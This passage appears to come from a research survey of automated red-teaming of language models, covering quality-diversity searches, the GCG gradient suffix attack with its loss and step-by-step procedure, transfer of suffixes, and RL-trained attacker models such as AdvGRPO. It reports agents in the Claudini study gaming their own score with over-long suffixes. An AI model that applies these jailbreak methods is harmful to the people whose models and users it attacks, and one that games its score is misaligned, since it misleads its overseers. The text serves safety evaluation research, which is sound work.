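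There is much less evidence of variety than the number of prompts might suggest. Dang and colleagues measured diversity as one minus self-BLEU and got about 0.84 for both methods on Ministral-8B. Because self-BLEU is slow to compute on large sets, they used a reduced version of RainbowPlus with only the highest-scoring prompt from each cell. The comparison therefore covers at most 100 prompts from each method, and it doesn't show whether the other 10,300 or so are new attacks or light rewordings.

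### Evolving labels instead of text

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, represents each individual as a short list of labels, including a main strategy and a text encoding method, and uses templates to turn the list into a prompt. Mutation changes a label and crossover swaps labels between two parents, so every child is well formed and a developer can see what it consists of. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length.

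The search filled 36 of those cells, or 16.7%, and stopped filling new ones at about the 20th of 30 generations. Mitra takes this as a sign that the budget was large enough to explore the space. It could also mean that the search had exhausted what its templates could express. There are exactly 36 pairs of strategy and encoding, and if the templates give each pair roughly one length, most of the 216 cells could never fill. Either way, the levelling-off reflects this set of labels and templates and is weak evidence of what other attacks would find.

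The judge also limits the results. It looks for refusal phrases, and it was wrong on about 12% of 50 manually checked responses, mostly because it counted ambiguous replies as refusals. Every run used the same vague placeholder instead of a specific forbidden request, so the scores measure compliance more than actual harm. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every strategy's best result was the same middle score for an ambiguous reply, so selection could not favor one strategy over another.

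### When a full grid misleads

A cell can be filled without containing a failure. Munshi and colleagues' search had its highest archive coverage, 72%, on GPT-5-Mini, where no cell passed their threshold for a serious failure. On GPT-OSS-20B, a competing method filled 395 cells and found serious failures in 73, while the evolutionary search filled only 227 but found them in 146. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) recommend reporting the share of cells visited separately from the share in which the search found a failure.

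Even a grid with a real failure in every cell can give a false impression of coverage. Suppose a search fills a ten-by-ten grid with one successful attack per cell, but the target's behaviour also depends on a property the grid does not record, such as the language of the prompt. If five languages matter, there are 500 combinations, and the archive contains examples of only 100 of them, or 20%. The search may have tried others, but the archive has no record of them.

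The 100 examples may also be unevenly distributed. If the most effective attacks are all in English, they will replace prompts in other languages in one cell after another, and the final archive may contain only English prompts. The results would then omit any failure that occurs only in another language, even if it affected every risk category and style.

Adding language as a third descriptor would solve this problem but make the grid five times as large. Each further property multiplies the number of cells again. Ten properties with five values each would split every original cell into almost 9.8 million combinations, far more than any query budget could cover, so every practical grid has to leave most properties out.

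*T-MAP* (2026), an evolutionary method for attacking agents, uses a grid of eight risk categories and eight attack styles. According to the paper, an attacker could fill most of such a grid by presenting one sequence of tool calls in different styles. The paper therefore also counts the different sequences of tool calls that led to a successful attack among all the prompts tried. Averaged over five environments, *T-MAP* found 21.8 such sequences and a plain evolutionary method found 12.8.

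On average, about 37 of the 64 cells in *T-MAP*'s final archive held an attack that the agent carried out in full. Since the whole search produced only about 22 distinct successful sequences, at least 15 of those cells must have repeated a sequence from another cell. The repeats may still have exposed different weaknesses, because one sequence of tools can serve different purposes, but a developer would get a much larger number by counting cells than by counting sequences.

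Even with perfect descriptors, partial coverage would guarantee nothing about the worst failure left. Shihab and Afrin make this argument about process reward models, which score the individual steps of another model's reasoning, but it applies to any grid. If a search covers 96% of the cells and developers repair every failure in them, they have not necessarily removed 96% of the danger, because the worst failure may be in a cell the search missed. Coverage below 100% can only limit how many cells still have an unrepaired failure.

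They illustrated this with a simulated grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew. When coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the severity of the worst remaining failure stayed at 95% of the original maximum. At 96% coverage, it was still 62% of that maximum.

A guarantee about the worst case needs information about the space between the tested attacks. Suppose every tested attack now has a severity of at most ε, every possible attack lies within distance r of a tested one, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then no attack can have a severity above

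ε + L × r.

L and r are hard to find for a language model. They depend on a measure of distance between attacks that captures everything that affects the target's response, and L may be very large. On GPT-OSS-20B, Munshi and colleagues saw small changes in a prompt's descriptors flip the response between high and low severity.

### Who chooses the descriptors, and what a cell discards

In most of these systems, the researchers choose the descriptors by hand. Samvelyan and colleagues, and Dang and colleagues, both list this as a limitation. But it also lets a developer whose safety policy has sections on fraud and on weapons read the results by section and see where the target needs work.

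*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* trains attackers to cover a grid whose risk categories come from Llama Guard 3, which also scores the target's responses. This choice of descriptors can create a blind spot. If Llama Guard 3 has no category for some kind of harm, the grid has no row for it, and the classifier is also less likely to flag it. The search could then fill the entire grid without anyone noticing the omission.

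Keeping one elite per cell loses information inside the cells too. Suppose two attacks in the same cell exploit different weaknesses, and one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 30%. The second will usually be discarded, for the same reason that a low-regret bandit rarely pulls a poor arm. The discarded attack might also have been a good parent for a stronger one.

Rainbow Teaming stores the target's response along with the prompt and compares new responses with the stored one. A prompt that once produced an unusually bad response by luck can therefore keep its cell even if other prompts work more reliably.

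RainbowPlus stores many prompts per cell, so it would keep both attacks in this example. But with about 100 prompts per cell on average, someone still has to work out which ones exploit the same weakness. The grid's labels don't help with this because all the prompts in a cell share them.

### Species instead of a grid

Another way to protect variety is to group similar prompts during the search. In evolutionary algorithms, these groups are called species. Nobody has to list categories in advance, but the program needs a measure of similarity and a rule for forming groups. Shelar and Desell tested two similarity measures and two grouping rules.

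The first measure compares sentence embeddings. The second uses a model trained to recognise whether one text implies another and treats two prompts as similar if each appears to imply the other.

The first grouping rule, leader–follower, makes the highest-scoring prompt in each species its leader. A new prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the leader. The second, incremental DBSCAN, links prompts that are close to each other and have enough close neighbours, then treats each linked chain as a species. Two prompts with little in common can therefore end up in the same species if a third prompt is close to both.

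Before running any searches, Shelar and Desell applied the four combinations of grouping rule and measure to 3,139 prompts from earlier runs. Chaining with embeddings produced 167 species, and only 1.7% of members were off-topic for their species. Chaining with implication produced ten species, one of which held 96% of the prompts assigned to a species, and 80.6% of members were off-topic. The leader–follower rule produced hundreds of species with either measure and far fewer off-topic members.

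They then ran full searches with each combination, and with an otherwise similar method without species. Each configuration had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations, all starting from the same 50 prompts. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct both wrote the prompts and served as the target. Fitness was the score OpenAI's moderation model gave the response for illicit content, reduced by 15% if the response was a refusal. The program usually took parents from the same species, but could mix three species when progress stalled. It stopped using a species that had not improved for seven generations.

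These are the median results at the end of the runs:

| Similarity measure and grouping rule | Species | Share of grouped prompts in the largest species | Mean fitness of the best 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader–follower | 89 | 4% | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, chaining | 55 | 20.5% | 0.80 |
| Implication, leader–follower | 60.5 | 7% | 0.63 |
| Implication, chaining | 2 | 99.5% | 0.80 |
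| No species | – | – | 0.60 |

The number of species did not predict quality. The configuration with two species tied for the highest fitness, although four of its ten runs ended with all the grouped prompts in a single species. The configuration with 89 species came third. Chaining had an estimated advantage over leader–follower of 0.05 with embeddings and 0.16 with implication, but both 95% intervals included zero, so ten runs are too few to establish that chaining is better.

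More species also did not mean more variety among the best attacks. Shelar and Desell measured the semantic diversity of the 50 highest-scoring prompts with a separate sentence encoder. Diversity fell during the search in every configuration, and neither grouping rule consistently slowed the fall. Some decline was likely, because the first 50 prompts evaluated were a random sample from four datasets, and any search that breeds from a small part of that sample will lose some of its range. But the main reason for having species is to prevent such a loss, and protecting them did not prevent it.

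The two configurations that tied on fitness found quite different prompts. Chaining with embeddings produced 21 species that scored above 0.9, covering 20 topics. With implication, the results above 0.9 included 70 prompts that belonged to no species. These prompts covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from the same starting topic. Reporting only the fitness of the best 50 prompts would have hidden this difference.

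The experiment does not isolate the effect of the grouping rule, because the leader–follower version also limits the size of each species and retires some prompts from breeding, while the chaining version does neither. All the runs used one target and one category of harm, and the topic labels depend on the starting prompts. Still, the difference between ten species and 167 on the same prompts is hard to dismiss. Without a preset grid, the tester chooses a similarity measure and a grouping rule instead of a list of categories, and that choice is harder to see.

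### Learning descriptors from results

A third approach is to describe a solution by how it performs against different opponents. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) tests this on three simple games, including Pong and a chase between a cat and a mouse. The algorithm evolves both sides in turn. To choose a varied set of cats for the next round, it plays every cat in the archive against a set of mice, then ranks the mice for each cat by how well that cat does against them. Two cats count as different if their rankings differ, even if nobody has a name for the difference. Choosing opponents this way gave better and more varied solutions than the original algorithm, which grouped opponents by preset measures of behaviour.

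The closest equivalent in red-teaming would be to run each attack against several models or defences and group attacks by which ones they beat. This could distinguish attacks that share a risk category and style but exploit different weaknesses. It would partly answer the objection that descriptors reflect only what the researchers thought of. However, the tester still has to choose the models or defences, and the method couldn't distinguish attacks that exploit different weaknesses if all of the chosen systems share those weaknesses. It would also require many queries, since testing 100 attacks once each against ten models takes 1,000 queries before the search has produced anything new.

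Anne and colleagues also let the cells move. Once their archive has its full number of cells, a solution that behaves differently enough from the rest becomes the centre of a new cell, and the archive drops one of the two most similar cells. The archive can adapt to behaviour that nobody anticipated, but its cells are always full, so archive coverage no longer indicates how much of the space the search has missed.

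## Gradient methods that use the target's weights

Gradient methods use the target's weights to choose which edits to an attack to test. The best known is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the forbidden request unchanged and optimises a suffix, a short string of tokens placed after it.

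### One step of the search

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change. This works well for attacks on image classifiers, because a program can make a pixel one per cent brighter. Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attack has to swap one token for another, and the gradient can be a poor guide to the effect of so large a change. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to choose candidate swaps, and then tests them.

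The search needs a loss, a number that falls as the attack improves. GCG's loss depends on how likely the target is to begin its reply with a chosen opening, normally a phrase that agrees to the request. For a request q, a suffix x and an opening made of the tokens y₁ to y_H, it is

L(x) = −Σ_h log p(y_h | q, x, y₁, …, y_{h−1}),

where p is the probability that the target assigns to each token of the opening, given everything before it. If the whole opening has a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8. At one in ten it is 2.3. Zou and colleagues scored an opening instead of a complete answer because a request has many possible answers, and they expected a target that had begun by agreeing to carry on.

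Each step then has four parts:

1. The program represents the token at each position i as a one-hot vector e_i, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all 0 except for a 1 at the current token. It computes the gradient g_i = ∇_{e_i} L, which gives a slope for every token that could stand at that position.
2. For each position, it shortlists the k tokens with the most negative slopes. Call this shortlist S_i.
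3. It makes B candidates, x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ᴮ⁾. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one randomly chosen position i changed to a random token from S_i.
4. It runs the target on every candidate to get the exact loss, and keeps the best: x ← argmin_b L(x⁽ᵇ⁾).

The winning candidate replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so the search can move in the wrong direction. Because the gradient's role is limited, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces it with a learned prediction but still tests every candidate exactly.

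### 256,000 suffixes out of 10⁹⁰

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens, shortlists of 256 tokens and 512 candidates per step. A run of 500 steps therefore tests up to 256,000 suffixes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰.

There are about 640,000 ways to change one token of a suffix, more than twice as many as the whole run can test. The search uses the gradient to cut these to a shortlist of 5,120, and each step tests about a tenth of them. This still takes many queries compared with other searches. Munshi and colleagues gave each method 15,000 queries in their 625-cell experiment, which would be enough for only 29 steps of this size.

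The gradient does help. *Claudini* (2026) compared 33 versions of earlier methods, with equal computing power, on the artificial task of forcing a model to output random tokens. GCG reached an average loss of 4.4 across five models, while the four methods that used no gradient ended between 10.5 and 15.7. The comparison left out the parts of each method designed specifically for jailbreaking, so it measures optimisation rather than success at attacking models.

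### Local swaps and starting points

GCG changes one token at a time. If two changes would lower the loss together but each raises it alone, the search will usually miss the pair, and a suffix has about 195 billion possible pairs of changes. *ADAPT* (2026), which studies GCG as a way to find text that strongly activates part of a network, found that the gradient also ranks single swaps poorly. It ranked many good swaps too low, and many that it ranked highly did badly when tested. Runs from the same starting point often produced different results, depending on which candidates they sampled.

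One remedy is to restart the search from a different point. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested this against a model trained to ignore planted instructions. Random starting points left GCG's success rate at 6%. A buffer, which stores earlier suffixes so that the search can return to them, gave 2%, although the difference may be luck at such low rates. Starting from a suffix that had already worked on another test case raised success to 16%. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) also found that starting from a strong earlier suffix helps the search. But reusing a successful suffix is a form of exploitation, since the search begins near a known failure, which is probably a bad place to look for a different one.

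Restarts worked much better in *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper replaced one run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30, then continued the four most promising for 50 steps each, which kept the total at 500. All ten runs began with the same suffix and differed only in their random draws. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, GCG's success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

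Some of this gain came from a better rule for choosing among the results. The usual rule picks the suffix with the lowest average loss over all the training requests, which can favour a suffix that does very well on easy requests and badly on hard ones. Xiao and colleagues gave extra weight to the half of the requests with the highest losses. Success was 55% or 65% when they used their rule for only one of the two choices, either which runs to continue or which suffix to return. These figures need some caution because the test prompts also told the target how to begin its reply, so the success was not due to the suffix alone. The standard deviations in one appendix table are also placeholders, according to its caption.

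The procedure searches broadly but returns only one of the 14 finished suffixes it produces and discards the rest. The other 13 might be more interesting to someone mapping failures, especially if they work on different requests.

Other methods explore within a single run. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that sometimes accepts a suffix with a slightly higher loss to escape a dead end. On Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but brought no clear gain when GPT-4o judged the replies. Because some requests are much harder than others, *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) lengthens the suffix, tests more candidates or adds steps after failed attempts.

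### When the loss falls and the harm does not rise

GCG's loss is a proxy because it covers only the first words of a reply, and a target can produce those words without going on to help.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 800 responses to GCG attacks on four open models. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed. Attacks with a lower loss met fewer outright refusals, but more of the replies were incomplete or did not really answer the request, and over 80% still failed. The researchers then inserted the opening that the attacks were meant to elicit into the reply themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, but the success rate was still not much higher.

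Zhu and colleagues replaced the standard opening with openings that each model was likely to produce and to follow with a full answer. This raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 16% to 70%, so a tester who had used only the standard opening would have thought the model far safer than it was.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced the proxy altogether. Their search looks for the suffix that maximises

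E[r(y)], with y drawn from p(· | q, x),

where r(y) is the judge's score for a complete reply y. At each step the program collects up to four replies, and the new loss favours suffixes that make the higher-scoring ones more likely and the others less likely. The same mathematics, known as a policy gradient, can train an attacker model, but here it changes a text. Because nearly every early reply is a refusal, the program adds a ready-made agreeing reply to give the search a direction. This roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B and raised it from 2% to 50% against one published defence.

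A search that optimises a judge's score can also end up exploiting the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with more than 6,000 human ratings. It measured how often a judge gives a harmful reply a higher score than a harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge's rate was 64% for ordinary GCG and 48% for the version by Geisler and colleagues. This result covers only one judge and one model, but it is what we would expect if the search had drifted towards replies that judges score wrongly.

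The same study found no clear connection between how long an attack had been running and how harmful people rated the replies. The optimisation may still have helped, because people rated only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and a longer search could have produced more of these without making each one more harmful. However, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) also reports that many common optimisation strategies have little effect on how harmful the outputs are. Adding repeated sampling of replies to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37%.

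A lenient judge can hide an attack's failures by counting them as successes. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan and colleagues measured a success rate of 93.3% when they checked for refusal phrases and 62.6% when they used GPT-4o as the judge. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

### Are gradient attacks still unreliable?

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommended methods that work directly on text. They argued that the space of prompts is vast and discrete, and that small changes in wording have large, unpredictable effects. But their own gradient attack had a 96% success rate against one of the 12 defences they tested, close to the 98% achieved by an attacker trained with reinforcement learning.

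In Tan and colleagues' tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, GCG succeeded only 4% of the time. This seems to support the pessimistic view, but each run tested at most 20,000 suffixes, less than a tenth of the standard number, so the search may have been too weak.

The strongest later results come from *Claudini*, in which AI agents designed the attack algorithms. The agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of the earlier methods, then repeatedly wrote and tested new versions. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier one. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist planted instructions, another new algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning.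 The agents developed that algorithm on smaller, unrelated models using only the random-token task.

These results are impressive, but both tests avoid the proxy problem because the text in the loss is the failure itself. In the first test, the failure is a wrong verdict of "safe". In the second, it is a fixed word that the attacker wants the model to print. When the failure is a long harmful answer, a better optimiser may only make the model produce the opening more reliably. The same gap appears in the artificial task, where the method by Geisler and colleagues came 31st out of 33 with its judge removed, although its judge-based loss had made GCG far more successful in real attacks.

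Much of the apparent progress since 2023 may also come from tuning settings. Only seven of the 33 versions had a lower average loss than plain GCG, and tuning GCG's settings lowered its average loss to 3.26, almost level with the best untuned successor at 3.23. The best agent-designed algorithms had an average loss of 1.85, but on Llama-2-7B they did slightly worse than plain GCG. The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as changing some tokens at random.

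The agents also gamed their own score. After running out of real improvements, one began using suffixes longer than the rules allowed and starting each run from the previous best. Its training loss fell sharply, with no benefit on new requests. The earlier methods overfitted too. After optimising on a single request, the best of them had a loss of 0.02 on that request and 0.91 on new ones, while the most successful agent-designed algorithm had losses of 0.13 and 0.23.

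So Nasr and colleagues' judgement still fits a standard GCG run with default settings, where an unsuccessful attack is little evidence that the model is robust. It fits less well when a tester has the weights, can tune the attack, and is testing whether the model will produce a known text.

### Transfer to other models

Testers without a commercial model's weights can optimise a suffix on an open model and then try it on the closed one. In 2023, Zou and colleagues' best single suffixes succeeded on 47.4% of requests with GPT-3.5, 34.5% with GPT-4 and 1.8% with Claude 2. Counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked raised these rates to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%.

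Over a 500-step run, the suffix's transfer to other models improved during the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the models it was optimised on did not get worse. The suffix was starting to overfit to those models.

Recent transfer rates are higher on average but vary widely between models. Suffixes that Xiao and colleagues optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on an average of 69.7% of requests across seven other models, compared with 52.5% for ordinary GCG. The rate was 93.2% on Mistral-7B, 56.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 7.2% on Gemma-7B. None of the seven is a current frontier model. The low rate on Gemma-7B is poor evidence that the model is safe, because the researchers did not run the search on its own weights in that experiment.

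*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Researchers can identify a direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing. Requests that align less with this direction are easier to jailbreak, and suffixes for them transfer more often. A tester who relies on transfer would therefore tend to find failures on requests the target was already less likely to refuse.

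### Many successes from one string

A suffix can also transfer between requests. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it then worked on 84 of 100 new ones. Counted by objective, the attack success rate is 84%, but all 84 successes use the same string and may well expose the same weakness. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that even a suffix optimised for a single request on a single model can transfer to other requests in this way.

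Embedding distance could easily miss this repetition, because the 84 prompts contain different requests and their embeddings will differ. Tava's rule of comparing only attacks that share an objective would not help, because each objective has just one attack. Ten runs may also produce ten strings that share no tokens but all work by making the same opening more likely.

The strings are usually gibberish because GCG's loss doesn't reward readable text. Some later methods add a term for fluency. Without one, the search doesn't favor prompts that an ordinary user might write, so a developer who repairs only what it finds may miss failures that such prompts trigger. Standard GCG also keeps its tokens in a fixed position in the prompt, while *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) treats position as another choice.

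A more serious limit is that GCG does not search over conversations. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) classes it as a single-turn attack, which fits its loss, since the loss scores the start of one reply to one prompt. Suppose a target fails only at the third message, after two harmless exchanges. Changing the first message changes the target's first reply, which may make the attacker's next message irrelevant. A search that swaps tokens in a fixed prompt can't account for those replies, so it would miss the failure however many steps it ran.

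## Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning

A trained attacker model can search over conversations because it reads the target's latest reply before writing its next message. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker by trial and error. After each batch of attacks, a training program adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely.

In the language of reinforcement learning, the attacker is a policy, a rule that gives every possible action a probability. Its actions are attacks. If π_θ(x | o) is the probability that an attacker with weights θ writes attack x for objective o, and r(x) is the judge's score for the target's reply, training tries to maximise

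J(θ) = E[r(x)], with x drawn from π_θ(· | o).

The gradient of this average is

∇J(θ) = E[r(x) ∇ log π_θ(x | o)],

so the program can estimate it by sampling some attacks and making each one more likely in proportion to its reward. The formula involves the gradient of the attacker only. GCG needs the target's weights, but a policy-gradient attacker can train against a commercial model that returns nothing but text.

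### Paying for the search in advance

A bandit or evolutionary search makes its queries while testing a target and usually starts over on the next one. A trained attacker makes most of its queries during training and retains the results in its weights, so it can then write an attack for a new objective without querying the target first. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained attackers against the safety filters of a financial-services system for 50 rounds, with 12 attacks on each of four objectives per round, or 2,400 attacks in all.

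A trained attacker can rival methods that run a new search for each request. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had their trained attacker write ten prompts per request with no feedback from the target. Against Qwen2.5-7B, at least one of the ten worked on 55.6% of requests. GCG succeeded on 61.6%, and two methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites each prompt succeeded on 45.0% and 48.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the trained attacker came last of the four, with 34.4%.

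### How GRPO changes the attacker

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since almost any attack might have worked on that objective. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, compares each attack with others that the attacker wrote for the same objective. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used it to improve a language model's mathematics. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes a group of G attacks for one objective.
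2. The program sends each attack to the target, and the judge scores the replies, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. The program computes each attack's advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
4. It makes the tokens of attacks with positive advantages more likely and those of attacks with negative advantages less likely.

If two of the 16 attacks in a group succeed, the mean reward is 2/16 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. Each success then has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. If fourteen succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.38 and each failure has an advantage of −2.65.

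| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 14 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

When all 16 attacks fail or all 16 succeed, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Training programs then set the advantages to zero or drop the group, so the attacker learns nothing from that group. The formula uses only the rewards, so if exactly two attacks succeed, each gets an advantage of +2.65 whether they are near-copies or expose different weaknesses.

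Two safeguards limit each update. The first, clipping, stops the program from reading too much into one batch. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the attacker wrote the attack. The program maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, set ε to 0.2. A token in a successful attack then gets no further push from that batch once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a failed attack gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, when ρ is still 1. It matters here because Bullwinkel and colleagues make two updates per batch.

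The second safeguard is a penalty for leaving the base model, the attacker as it was before training. For each token, the program subtracts β times

π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1,

where π_ref is the base model's probability for the token. This is zero when the two models agree. It is 0.016 for a token whose probability has risen from 10% to 12%, and 0.81 for one that has risen from 10% to 50%. Perez and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to preserve variety, and it also helps to keep the attacks readable.

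### When every attack fails

If each attack succeeds with probability s, a group contains at least one success and one failure with probability

1 − (1 − s)^G − s^G.

The chance that the attacker can learn from a group of 16 attempts is 81% when the success rate s is 10%, 15% when s is 1%, and 1.6% when s is 0.1%. Against a robust target, the attacker may almost never see a group it can learn from, which is known as the problem of sparse rewards.

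In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker to plant instructions in material that an agent reads. Their targets included two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Attackers trained directly against either one succeeded on none of 560 test cases, even with ten attempts at each. Yin and colleagues then trained the same base attacker against GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, followed by Luna and then Terra. With ten attempts per case, the finished attacker succeeded on 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. A trained attacker that never succeeds is therefore poor evidence that the target is safe, because it may never have had a success to learn from during training.

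The attacker's success depended heavily on which easier targets it trained on first. After training on GPT-5-nano and then Luna, it succeeded on 87.5% of cases against Luna, compared with 1.4% when GPT-4o-mini was the first target instead. Leaving Luna out of the sequence cut success against Terra to 1.6%. An easier target helps only if some attacks that work on it also work on the next one, so Yin and colleagues test the attacker against each new target before training on it.

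Training against weaker models first probably affects which failures the attacker finds, although the experiment did not measure this. The attacker starts on the strong model with tactics that worked on weaker ones, so it should be better at finding weaknesses the models share than those unique to the strong model.

Other systems make the rewards less sparse in different ways. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) first trains its attacker against three copies of the target with deliberately damaged safety training, starting with the weakest. Liu, Kemik and colleagues use a graded score that ranks a partly compliant reply above a flat refusal, even when neither counts as a success.

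Sparse rewards also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose no attack works, but the judge wrongly reports a success 1% of the time. About 15% of groups of 16 will then contain a false success, usually only one, with an advantage of +3.87. The attacker will learn only from these errors. Liu, Kemik and colleagues confirmed that their judge, the language model Opus 4.8, sometimes credited an attack with breaking the intended policy when it had not. They did not measure how often this happened across all attacks, or show that the attacker had learned to exploit it.

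### AdvGRPO

AdvGRPO, a system developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, trains an attacker in two stages. The attacker first learns to write single messages, then continues training from the resulting weights on conversations of up to three turns. The target, GPT-4.1, stays fixed in both stages. Separately, an attacker from the first stage can train together with a defender, a target model that learns to resist it.

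In the conversation stage, the attacker receives a reward for each message based on the reply to it, so it can learn which messages worked, not just whether the whole conversation did. An earlier method, SEMA, has the attacker write all its messages without seeing any replies.

GPT-4.1 also serves as the judge, and it scores up to three reward channels. The main one rates the target's reply from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the objective (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), and combines the ratings as

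a(c + d) / 200.

A refusal scores close to zero because *a* multiplies everything else. A reply that fits the objective perfectly and has full detail but no harmful content still scores 0.5, so the attacker gets a substantial reward for replies that no safety team would count as failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the final success rates with a separate classifier.

A second channel, with half the weight, rates the attack itself on whether it keeps to the objective, follows the strategy in the attacker's instructions and reads fluently. The third applies only to attackers that reason in writing before they attack, and penalises them for refusing the task in that reasoning, as they often began by doing. The program normalises each channel's scores within its group before adding them, because a channel whose scores vary little would otherwise have almost no influence.

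The best attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on conversations. In testing, it could send up to five messages per objective. The table gives its success rates on AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard lists of forbidden requests. Training used other requests from AdvBench but none from HarmBench.

| Target | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (the training target) | 90.0% | 91.0% |
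| Phi-4-mini | 90.8% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.3% | 86.0% |

Before training, the same model with the same instructions succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 59.1% of the AdvBench requests and 60.0% of the HarmBench ones. Training made a larger difference to single-message attacks, raising their success rate from 23.3% to 79.1% on AdvBench and from 33.0% to 79.5% on HarmBench. Removing refusals alone did not help. In conversation, a version of the 14-billion-parameter model without refusals did slightly worse than the ordinary one, succeeding on 52.5% of AdvBench requests and 55.0% of HarmBench requests.

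An attacker of the same size trained with SEMA did better than AdvGRPO on AdvBench against GPT-4.1, at 92.5%, but worse on HarmBench, at 84.5%. The transfer test was also easier than it looks, since all three unseen targets are small open models. Yin and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer. Without further training, their attacker succeeded on 47.3% of cases against the newer GPT-6-Luna, with ten attempts per case.

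### Different wording, same framing

As AdvGRPO's attackers improved, their attacks narrowed to a small set of framings. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to prevent this by controlling the attacker's entropy, meaning how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens.

Their first remedy was a bonus for higher entropy. It applied only when average entropy fell below a set level, and only to the first five tokens of an attack, which they expected to determine the strategy. The bonus was hard to tune. With its maximum strength at 0.1, entropy stayed moderate, but at 0.15 the bonus outweighed the reward and the attacks became incoherent. The second remedy, OPEFO, adjusts how much each token contributes to an update so that the changes in entropy roughly cancel out.

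To compare them, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three attackers for 200 steps each, one with each remedy and one with neither, and sampled eight attacks per objective. The entropy bonus raised the mean embedding distance between attacks on the same objective from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowered self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.30, but it also cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. OPEFO left embedding distance and success rate almost unchanged. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the bonus had mostly varied the surface of one basic approach. More random word choice evidently doesn't ensure more varied strategies, and the reward provided no incentive to find a second strategy once one worked.

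The comparison includes no untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much training reduced variety. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) does compare trained attackers with their base model, whose successful attacks were only slightly more diverse on average. The amount of narrowing depends on the set-up. AdvGRPO rewards the attacker for following the strategy in its instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that training with several different sets of instructions might help, but they did not try it.

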